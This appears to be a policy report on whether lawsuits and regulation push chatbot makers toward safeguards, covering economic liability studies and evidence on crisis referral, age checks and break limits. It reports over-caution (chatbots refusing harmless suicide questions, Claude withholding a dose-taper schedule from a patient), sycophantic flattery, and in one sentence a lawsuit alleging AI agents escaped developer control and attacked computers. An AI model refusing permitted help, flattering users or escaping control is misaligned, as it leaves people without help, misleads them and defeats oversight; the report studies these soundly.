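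Private groups have tried to act as public enforcers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund filed with three other nonprofits in November, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. It alleges that AI agents escaped their developers' control and attacked other organisations' computers. The groups want a court order rather than damages, so they don't have to put a dollar value on anyone's injury. But California allows private plaintiffs to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits will have to show that they suffered such a loss, which the state's attorney general wouldn't have to do.

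## Whether companies add safeguards under legal pressure

Even if few victims win in court, the threat of lawsuits could change how companies behave. Consumer chatbots are too new for a good test, but economists have measured the effect of legal pressure in older industries. The most useful studies compare companies that came under new pressure with similar companies that didn't.

### Insurance for oil wells

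When an oil well stops producing, its owner has to seal it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater or leak methane. A small company can escape this cost by going bankrupt. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to hold a bond, a form of insurance against environmental costs that the driller fails to pay. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to study what happens when judgment-proof companies can't avoid these costs as easily.

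Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare output between companies already under the new rule and similar companies not yet under it. For the other outcomes, Boomhower compared Texas before and after the change, and checked some results against Louisiana, which had no such change. Boomhower found the following effects.

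| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry within a year | rose from about 10% to about 16% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of companies | fell 5% |
| Wells that departing companies abandoned, per site they operated | fell 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | fell 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig | fell 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

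The smallest companies were the most likely to leave the industry. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the first year of the rule, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7% left in both years. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations by large drillers hardly changed, while the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. The improvement therefore came partly from careless companies closing rather than from companies becoming more careful. Most of the closed companies' production moved to larger companies with better records, so oil production in Texas fell little.

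The result for blowouts is less certain than the others because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies. The data therefore don't show whether the companies the law affected most had fewer blowouts.

A start-up that sells a companion app and couldn't pay damages for one death is in much the same position as a small Texas driller. Compulsory insurance might make it more careful or drive it out of business. Driving it out would help only if small AI companies are more dangerous than large ones, as small drillers were, and nobody has shown that they are. The Texas results suggest that an insurance requirement would change little for a company as large as OpenAI, at least for harms it could already afford to pay for.

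Companies can also escape legal pressure by selling the risk. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and reports that low-value wells tended to pass to smaller companies. Five years later, idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed than those that hadn't. Texas had more than 12,000 abandoned wells without a solvent owner in April 2026, up 37% in a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow*. An AI company could try something similar by moving its riskiest chatbot into a separate firm with few assets.

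### Insurance for fuel tanks

Cleaning up after a leaking underground fuel tank can cost more than a petrol station is worth. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that compulsory insurance worked better for these tanks than fines or mandates. Small firms escaped fines by declaring bankruptcy, and they ignored mandates because regulators couldn't monitor every station. Checking that a station has insurance is much easier than checking that it maintains its tanks.

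A companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), measured what happened when Michigan moved from a public fund to private insurance for tank leaks. Until 1995, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each ran a public fund that paid for leaks and charged every owner the same fee, however old the tank. After Michigan's fund ran out of money, station owners there had to buy private insurance starting in July 1995, while Illinois and Indiana kept their public funds. One private insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

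The researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, gives the average number of leaks a year per 100 sites.

| Sites | Before the switch | After the switch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all sites | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois, all sites | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Michigan, stations open throughout | 8.08 | 3.51 | 57% |
| Illinois, stations open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 | 41% |

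Yin, Kunreuther and White estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. These figures assume that, without the switch, Michigan's leaks per 100 sites would have fallen by the same amount as Illinois's. But Michigan had more leaks to begin with, so it had more room to improve. If its rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks.

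Private insurance seems to have affected which stations closed, though it didn't force more of them to close. The share of active sites fell almost equally in Michigan and Illinois. The Michigan sites that shut had leaked much more often in the past than the Illinois ones, which accounts for half of Michigan's advantage. The other half came from stations that stayed open and leaked less, partly because their owners removed old tanks.

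Owners were insured both before and after the switch, so the study measures the effect of basing the price on risk, not the effect of having insurance. An insurer could price chatbot coverage by risk only if it knew which features predict harm. Tank insurers could look at a tank's age, material and history of leaks. They also had a good chance of learning about a leak, because owners who concealed one risked a penalty of $11,000 a day and buyers usually tested the soil before purchasing a site. A chatbot company's insurer might never learn that the chatbot had made someone's delusions worse.

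The figures also support mandates more than Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther's argument does. Leaks fell by almost half in Illinois without private insurance, probably in part because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. State inspectors found that 91% to 95% of sites in the three states had installed the required leak detectors. Inspectors can easily see whether a detector is there, but not whether someone maintains it properly all year. Similarly, a rule requiring chatbots to show a crisis number is easier to check than one requiring careful testing.

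### Liability and medical implants

Liability can also make companies stop supplying a product. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek the plastic for its implants and could afford to pay. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced numerous lawsuits around the same time. DuPont and other suppliers of raw materials began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including heart valves and other devices not involved in these cases.

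*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, because their own failures could have reduced interest in them. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. This difference makes it less likely that the decline was simply due to patients losing interest in implants. Material suppliers' own patenting didn't fall, since implants were a small part of their business.

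In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration of the exemption's possible effect. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they didn't subtract the benefit of any injuries avoided because fewer risky devices reached the market, so their study shows that innovation fell but not whether society was worse off overall.

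Galasso and Luo mention AI as an industry where the same thing could happen. They expect large suppliers to leave a market when harms are hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. The market for companion apps built on another company's language model fits this description quite well. Suppose a model provider has revenue of $10 billion a year, including $5 million from companion apps, and expects lawsuits over those apps to cost $10 million a year. It could try to charge the apps more, as the provider does in Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain. But if it can't estimate the legal risk confidently, it may prefer to cut them off, since it would lose only 0.05% of its revenue, even though an app maker might lose its whole business.

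Greater liability doesn't usually reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two large earlier studies, one of them their own, which found that greater liability went with more research spending or more patents on average. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent a safer product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study by Galasso and Luo, did find that lawsuits over a category of medical device reduced new product launches in that category, including by companies that weren't defendants. It found no such fall in other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

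These results matter for proposals to hold AI developers liable for what other businesses do with their models. Such liability might at first lead to safer models, fewer suppliers for companion apps, or both, depending partly on whether the developer can reduce the risk itself. DuPont couldn't redesign Vitek's implant, but a model developer can change how its model responds to a suicidal user.

### Malpractice and the quality of care

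Chatbot harm is more like medical malpractice than like harm from oil wells or fuel tanks. Patients are often already ill, so it can be hard to tell whether a doctor's mistake made them worse, and many injured patients never sue.

The evidence that liability improves health care is weak. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between a doctor's or hospital's liability risk and the quality of care. The review found no evidence that greater liability risk went with fewer avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. Results were more mixed for other measures, such as patient satisfaction and whether doctors followed recommended procedures. Of the 12 studies of these measures, seven found no association and five found one in at least some analyses.

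The studies measured liability by the number of claims, the cost of insurance or changes in state malpractice law (Sage and Underhill, 2020, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*). Goldberg and Zipursky's objection to the product safety studies applies here too, because most of these measures compare more liability with somewhat less, not with none.

Insurance may also explain some of the weak results. Malpractice insurers usually base premiums more on a doctor's specialty and location than on the doctor's own record. A careful surgeon may therefore pay about as much as a careless one, just as owners of old and new fuel tanks paid similar amounts under Michigan's public fund. A large AI company that pays for many of its own losses would save more by preventing losses than an insured surgeon would.

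The standard of care the law expects of doctors may affect treatment more than the damages they have to pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied changes in the standard that state courts used to judge negligence. They found evidence that treatment may have improved where the law began to expect a higher clinical standard, but no evidence that it got worse where states capped damages for pain and suffering. If the same is true of chatbots, a clear legal standard for responding to a suicidal user could do more to protect users than larger damages would. However, medicine had established standards for courts to adopt, and chatbot makers are still working theirs out.

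### A timeline of chatbot safety changes

OpenAI made a series of safety changes after August 2025, though the lawsuits against it may not have caused them. On August 26, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which described ChatGPT's safeguards and their weaknesses. According to The Peak's *OpenAI bolsters ChatGPT mental health safeguards*, the post appeared hours after news of the lawsuit.

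OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so sooner. It admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might first give a suicidal user a hotline number but, many messages later, give an answer its training was supposed to prevent. The company also promised parental controls and said it was exploring a way to contact someone the user trusted.

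A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days and said the work had already begun. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced software to estimate whether a user is under 18, and *Introducing parental controls* (2025) followed on September 29. OpenAI began releasing age prediction more widely in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026).

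On October 29, 2025, Character.AI went further by announcing that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit their daily chat time until then. It attributed the decision partly to news reports and questions from regulators.

The table places the main changes beside the legal and political events that came before them.

| Date | Company's change or announcement | Suits, hearings, inquiries and laws shortly before |
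|---|---|---|
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI starts reminding users to take breaks | May 21: a judge lets the main claims in *Garcia* go ahead against Character.AI |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI describes weaknesses in its safeguards and promises parental controls | Same day: Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 16, 2025 | OpenAI announces age prediction | September 11: the FTC orders seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots. Same day: Raine's father and Megan Garcia testify at a Senate hearing |
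| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | September: California's legislature passes SB 243 |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI reports that it has improved ChatGPT's responses to distress | October 13: California's governor signs SB 243 |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chats for minors | September: more families sue Character.AI. October 28: senators introduce a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors |
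| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI rolls out age prediction | November 6: seven more suits against OpenAI. January 1: SB 243 takes effect |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | January: Character.AI and other defendants agree to settle *Garcia* and similar cases |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI begins offering Trusted Contact | February: a court coordinates 12 suits. April: families sue over the Tumbler Ridge shooting |
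| July 13, 2026 | OpenAI starts alerting parents if it bans their teenager's linked account for violent activity | June: Florida sues OpenAI |

Some of these changes closely match the complaints that preceded them. OpenAI added its alert to parents less than three months after the Tumbler Ridge families sued over a flagged account that the company hadn't reported. But the match doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes, because the same shooting also led to press coverage and Altman's apology.

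### Why the timeline doesn't identify the cause

Legal and political events were so frequent in late 2025 that almost any OpenAI announcement would have followed one. Between August 26 and November 6, the longest gap between the events in the right-hand column was 27 days, so even announcement dates chosen at random would have fallen within four weeks of a suit, a hearing, an inquiry or a new law.

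The pressures also increased one another. The Raine lawsuit made public the conversations that journalists reported on, and Adam's father then testified in the Senate. Lawmakers cited cases like Adam's in arguing for new rules. Without the lawsuit, there would have been less publicity and perhaps weaker laws, so it may not be possible to say whether the lawsuit, the publicity or the regulation caused parental controls.

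Companies can also respond to a law before it passes. SB 243, which required break reminders for known minors, was already before California's legislature when OpenAI introduced its own reminders in August 2025. The bill may have prompted that change even though it became law later.

OpenAI began work on some safeguards before the lawsuits. Three weeks before the Raine suit, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it introduced the break reminders and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It was also developing tools to detect distress. The lawsuit probably influenced when OpenAI described its safeguards, as the company strongly implied, but it is harder to know whether the suit changed what OpenAI built.

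OpenAI's own explanations don't settle this. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". That may be true, but a defendant has little to gain from saying a lawsuit forced it to make its product safer. In California, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because the rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from making one. But courts there allow this evidence in strict product liability claims, which several of the families have also brought.

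Commercial motives could explain some of the changes. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced the feature while preparing to allow adult content. That plan required a way to tell adults from children, so OpenAI had a reason to build age prediction even if nobody had sued.

Customers can put strong pressure on a company to keep a less safe model, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer unsatisfactory answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. OpenAI (2026) said some of these subscribers needed more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's way of talking. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI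 is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI may have retired GPT-4o in response to the lawsuits, several of which concerned that model. The retirement could equally have been routine, because OpenAI retired three other old models from ChatGPT on the same day. Either way, retiring GPT-4o in February lost the company much less business than it would have in August.

A company that bears only a small share of the harm will still add guardrails that cost it almost nothing. OpenAI later tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT notice risks that build up over time, and found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. A company would have little reason to reject a safeguard like that, even under weak liability. Character.AI's decision is more informative about the effect of legal pressure because the company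 gave up a service that some of its customers valued, though families, regulators and journalists were all pressing it at the same time.

### What comparison would work

Researchers could borrow the older studies' method. They would run the same test conversations, including long ones about suicide and delusions, on many chatbots every month. They could then compare chatbots whose makers had come under new legal pressure with those whose makers hadn't.

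Suppose one company's chatbot gives dangerous answers in 5% of the tests before a lawsuit and 2% a year later. Over the same year, the rate at similar companies that faced no lawsuit falls from 4% to 3%. The sued company improved by three percentage points and the others by one, so the lawsuit might account for the remaining two. Without the other companies for comparison, a researcher would have credited the lawsuit with all three.

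Companies that the lawsuit didn't affect are hard to find. Device makers in Galasso and Luo's later study reacted to lawsuits against their rivals, and OpenAI's lawyers presumably read the *Garcia* ruling against Character.AI. If rivals also become more careful, comparing them with the sued company will make the lawsuit look less effective than it was. Comparing different harms within one company may work better. If ChatGPT's answers on suicide improved after a lawsuit about suicide, but its answers on tax and medication didn't, a general improvement in the model would be a poor explanation.

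Researchers could also compare states, because state laws take effect on known dates. They could open accounts in California and in a state without a similar law, then run the same tests before and after California's law takes effect. But companies often release the same product nationwide, and then the two states would show no difference even if the law had caused a change. Comparing chatbots the law covers with those it exempts would avoid this problem, provided the two kinds are similar enough.

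Under Adam's Law, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, so researchers could also compare chatbots from companies just above and just below that line. But only a few chatbot makers will be near it, far fewer than the thousands of drillers in Texas.

### Care before harm and responses after it

In the standard economic model, a company chooses its level of care before anyone gets hurt, because it expects to pay if someone does. Even a perfect study of how companies respond to lawsuits would not test this part of the economic argument. Most of the timeline shows companies changing their products after a death.

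A company that ignored every risk until a family sued, then fixed the problem within a month, would look responsive, and each fix could protect many later users. But the first victims of each new danger would have had no protection, and there would be more such victims as long as the company kept releasing new features.

Adding safeguards after a lawsuit doesn't prove that a company neglected safety before it, because the company may have honestly misjudged the danger and learned about it from the lawsuit. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions, so it took some care before *Garcia*, the first major lawsuit against a chatbot maker over a suicide. But in August 2025, it admitted that this protection could weaken in long conversations.

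The documents that plaintiffs are now seeking could help show whether OpenAI didn't know about the weakness or had too little incentive to fix it. If OpenAI discovered the weakness only shortly before announcing it, stronger liability would have helped mainly by making the company look harder. If its engineers had known for a year and managers had rejected a fix because it would reduce use, that would be much more direct evidence of under-investment, and would also show what the fix would have cost, which is not in any public announcement.

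## Whether lawmakers and courts know which guardrails work

A company's decision to reject a fix is evidence of carelessness only if the fix would have worked. To find a company negligent for lacking a safeguard, a court has to decide that a reasonable company would have had it, and a legislature that requires a safeguard has to believe it does more good than harm. Courts and legislatures have very little evidence about what happens to chatbot users.

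A chatbot can protect a suicidal user only if it notices the danger and responds well, and the user then does something that helps. Most studies cover only what the chatbot does. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or their search for help.

### Crisis-line referral

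Almost every major chatbot already refers suicidal users to outside help. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, each beginning with a statement of suicidal thoughts (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in its first reply. The scripted user then declined each recommendation, up to ten times.

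The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept urging the user to seek outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. Persistent chatbots didn't always check on the user, however. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also persistent. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues think it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. A court could therefore find that a company whose chatbot never suggested outside help fell below industry practice, but there is no common practice for what a chatbot should do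 after that first suggestion.

Results also depend on what counts as a good referral. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one step the clinicians wanted in 35.3% of conversations, though most of those replies still offered some route to help.

It is much less clear that people use the crisis line number a chatbot gives them. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, despite the chatbots' referrals, and some found the referral distressing. People often don't follow referrals from other people either. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* summarises a study in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers whom an American helpline referred to mental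 health care went on to use it.

There seems to be no published randomised trial of crisis referral by a general-purpose chatbot. The nearest evidence is a trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, reported in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts but were reluctant to contact the helpline. Half got a message tailored to their reason for not calling, and half got the usual advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given the usual advice. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of less than about ten percentage points.

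Both rates were far above the usual one, which is under 10% for people who go on to the contact page after taking the site's ordinary self-test. At the end, everyone in the trial was offered two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and this may have mattered more than the wording. The trial can't confirm this, because every group saw the buttons and people who volunteer for a study may be more willing to click.

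### Break reminders and time limits

No published trial appears to have tested break reminders in chatbots either. The closest measurement comes from internal documents of the video app TikTok, reported in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). The company tested a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use, and teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or 1.4%. A reminder after three hours would reach fewer people.

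Longer breaks may do more. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. The participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, so the result may not hold for people who use it for company. The study also doesn't show that a reminder would get anyone to stop.

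Session length may be the wrong thing to limit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that how often young adults used chatbots, and how their use changed over time, might be better signs of dependence than session length. A teenager who opens a companion app for five minutes 20 times a day uses it for 100 minutes, which is within both the one-hour session limit and the two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) proposes break prompts that become more frequent as use increases, but only as a design idea.

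Reminding isolated people that a chatbot isn't human could make them feel more alone. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo raise this concern. They point out that people who become attached to chatbots generally know what they are talking to, and that some confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human. They haven't tested the concern in a trial, and they call for research on when to show reminders and when to pause them.

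### Detecting distress in long conversations

OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations fits the test results, though those results are not entirely clear. Models in *DistressBench* scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several turns, but the clinicians' labels for individual turns were too unreliable to show why. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots often miss warning signs that a simulated teenager spreads over several messages. They found almost no research on how well chatbots detect risk in real conversations as they happen.

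Separate software that reads the whole conversation looks promising. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) used a Claude model to check transcripts from Sona, a mental health chatbot. On a separate set of conversations that clinical experts had labelled, the software caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of the 309 without them.

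If those rates held for ChatGPT, the software would raise about four false alarms for each correct one, compared with 35 for the detector in the earlier example. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because the 309 conversations excluded borderline cases, which are the hardest to judge. The software also ran only after a conversation had ended, so it could alert a clinician but couldn't interrupt a dangerous exchange.

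*K-Bench* (2026) found that leading models consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker models repeatedly failed to explore risk. This could help a plaintiff suing the maker of a weaker model, because a rival's better model is evidence that the maker could have done more.

### Limits on memory and human-like behaviour

Adam's Law turns memory off by default for children, but no published trial seems to have tested whether this protects them. The evidence on limiting human-like behaviour is indirect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who saw it as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships, but the trial didn't compare more and less human-like versions,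 so it can't show what a limit would achieve.

Limits on flattery have better evidence behind them. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* describes experiments, published in *Science*, in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is close to the comparison a legislator needs, since a ban on flattery would replace the first chatbot with the second. But the experiments measured what people thought and intended, which may not last, and didn't test whether less flattery prevents delusions or suicide.

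Making an existing companion chatbot colder can also hurt people. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected, went through something like grief and stopped using it. This is a single case from Reddit, but it suggests that a company that has to remove human-like features might do better to remove them gradually.

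Limits on emotional reliance can also conflict with keeping a suicidal person talking. In one of Nepal and colleagues' conversations, the user declined a crisis line and Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." If a chatbot said this to a child, a court might treat it as encouraging emotional reliance, which Adam's Law aims to prevent. The reply might also keep the child talking, and nobody has tested which effect is larger.

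### Age assurance

Age checks protect children only by determining who gets other safeguards, so they can't help more than those safeguards do, and most of those haven't been tested in trials. No published study appears to have measured whether age checks reduce harm from chatbots.

The drawbacks of an age check are easier to estimate. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users who are minors and 450 million who are adults, and the check misclassifies 5% of each group. It would treat 2.5 million minors as adults and 22.5 million adults as minors. Those adults would have to prove their age another way or accept a two-hour limit.

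States are nonetheless converging on age estimation. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires companies to estimate users' ages, and that its draft regulations accept mostly the same methods as California's.

### Referral to a person

When a clinician contacts the user, the distressed person doesn't have to make the call. Glasner and colleagues studied this with Sona in two groups of American adults recruited online. A questionnaire answer about suicidal thoughts triggered an alert in both groups, and in the second group a conversation could also trigger one.

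| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Average time until a clinician tried to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians were fast but failed to reach most people. They reached a larger share of the second group, perhaps because the team also sent text messages. In that group, only one of 71 completed assessments found someone with current suicidal thoughts. That person had made a plan, and the clinician requested a welfare check, which led to a police visit. The seven users interviewed were mostly surprised by the contact but appreciated it. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any harm.

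Clinician review is also hard to scale. If 1.35 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week, OpenAI would need about 17,000 full-time clinicians to spend half an hour on each. OpenAI says its Trusted Contact feature needs only a small trained team to review the conversations that software flags. No published trial appears to have tested whether the feature helps.

### Measurements of over-caution

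A safeguard can also make a chatbot withhold help. Zuromski and colleagues cite one study in which many chatbots refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?", and another in which only 4% of answers to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content.

The most detailed test of whether AI models withhold medical information is *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), by a physician who registered the hypotheses before the main data collection. The study collected 3,600 answers from six models to 60 medical scenarios. It scored each answer for harmful statements and, on a scale from 0 to 4, for leaving out information the person needed. In 22 pairs of scenarios, essentially the same problem came once from a patient and once from a doctor.

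In one pair, a patient has ten days of the anti-anxiety drug alprazolam left and can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but in all five graded answers it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave one all five times.

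| Model | Omission score, patient asks | Omission score, doctor asks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.53 | 2.15 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The gaps come from unrounded scores. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which returned blank answers to a third of the doctors' questions in the main run.

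These results need a lot of caution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, including its own. When a Google model scored them, the average gap fell from 0.38 to 0.22, and most of what remained came from Llama 4. The gap for Claude Opus fell to 0.06. Two other judges found smaller average gaps that could be due to chance. The doctor's version also differed from the patient's in ways other than the credential, including the wording and some clinical details.

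Gringras chose scenarios in which safety training was likely to conflict with good care, so the results don't show how often chatbots withhold information in ordinary use. Some of the caution may also be right, since the study's own model answer for the alprazolam case warns that ten days is too short for a safe full reduction.

The study is weaker still as evidence that legal fears cause over-caution, because it didn't measure legal pressure. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps. The data didn't support this, but with only five models, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship. Omissions can also have other causes. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that omissions accounted for most of the potential harm even in AI recommendations meant for physicians.

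### Liability for silence

In the legal article *Defensive AI*, Gringras argues that a company can create one kind of liability by guarding against another. A chatbot that gives less medical advice will give bad advice less often, but it may also leave out information that would have saved the user.

American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. But someone who starts to help must take reasonable care, and may be liable if carelessness increases the danger. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.*, a 1935 New York case, a department store's staff moved a sick woman to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store hadn't owed her medical care, but it had put her where no passer-by would see that she needed an ambulance.

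Gringras imagines a woman whose headaches, weight loss and poor peripheral vision suggest a tumour. A chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes. Reassured, she doesn't see a doctor, so the partial answer leaves her worse off than no answer would have. Her lawyer could ask the same model the same question while posing as a doctor. If it mentioned a tumour, that would be evidence that a safer design already existed.

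The argument is plausible when a chatbot falsely reassures a patient, but it fits the alprazolam case badly, because there the chatbot warned the patient and urged them to get help. The article also calls the withholding deterministic, which the later *IatroBench* results don't support. Because the duty begins only when a company starts to help, a cautious lawyer might recommend refusing all medical questions, which would make over-caution worse. If courts accepted the argument, it would at least partly correct the imbalance described earlier, in which a company pays for harmful answers but gains little from helpful ones.

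### California's three-hour reminder

Lawmakers can end up reversing a safeguard they chose without testing it first, as happened with California's break reminders. SB 243's requirement to remind known minors every three hours to take a break took effect in January 2026. That September, Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which removes the reminder after a year and later adds the one-hour and two-hour limits.

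The three-hour rule can be read as a guess. No trial supported the number, and TikTok's experience suggested that even a one-hour prompt would do little. If one hour is the right limit for a session, a reminder at three hours came much too late. Companies also had to build a feature for a rule that lasted only a year.

The other reading is that lawmakers quickly corrected a weak rule. They replaced it less than nine months after it took effect, and an unnecessary reminder every three hours probably did little harm in the meantime. They also made the reminder rule more flexible. Under the text on GovBuddy, companies must still provide "usage reminders" and repeat the notice that the chatbot is AI, but they can choose how often.

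Lawmakers acted quickly, but there is little sign that they knew whether the first rule worked. No published study seems to have measured its effect on teenagers' chatbot use, and SB 243's annual reports could not have helped because none were due yet. The legislature therefore replaced one untested number with two others. OPB reports that academics generally recommend no more than an hour of social media a day, but that advice doesn't show that a one-hour limit on chatbots prevents harm.

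A mistake in setting the new time limits would also matter more than a mistake in setting the reminders, because a child can ignore a reminder but a limit ends the conversation. The law states no exception for a child who is in crisis when the hour runs out.

### Fixed rules and duties to test

Lawmakers can avoid choosing the number by requiring companies to test their safeguards, report incidents and fix what fails. Adam's Law does some of this alongside its fixed limits. Companies must let outsiders report incidents to them directly, and an auditor's report must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work. This approach shifts some of the need for expertise about chatbots from the legislature to the auditor.

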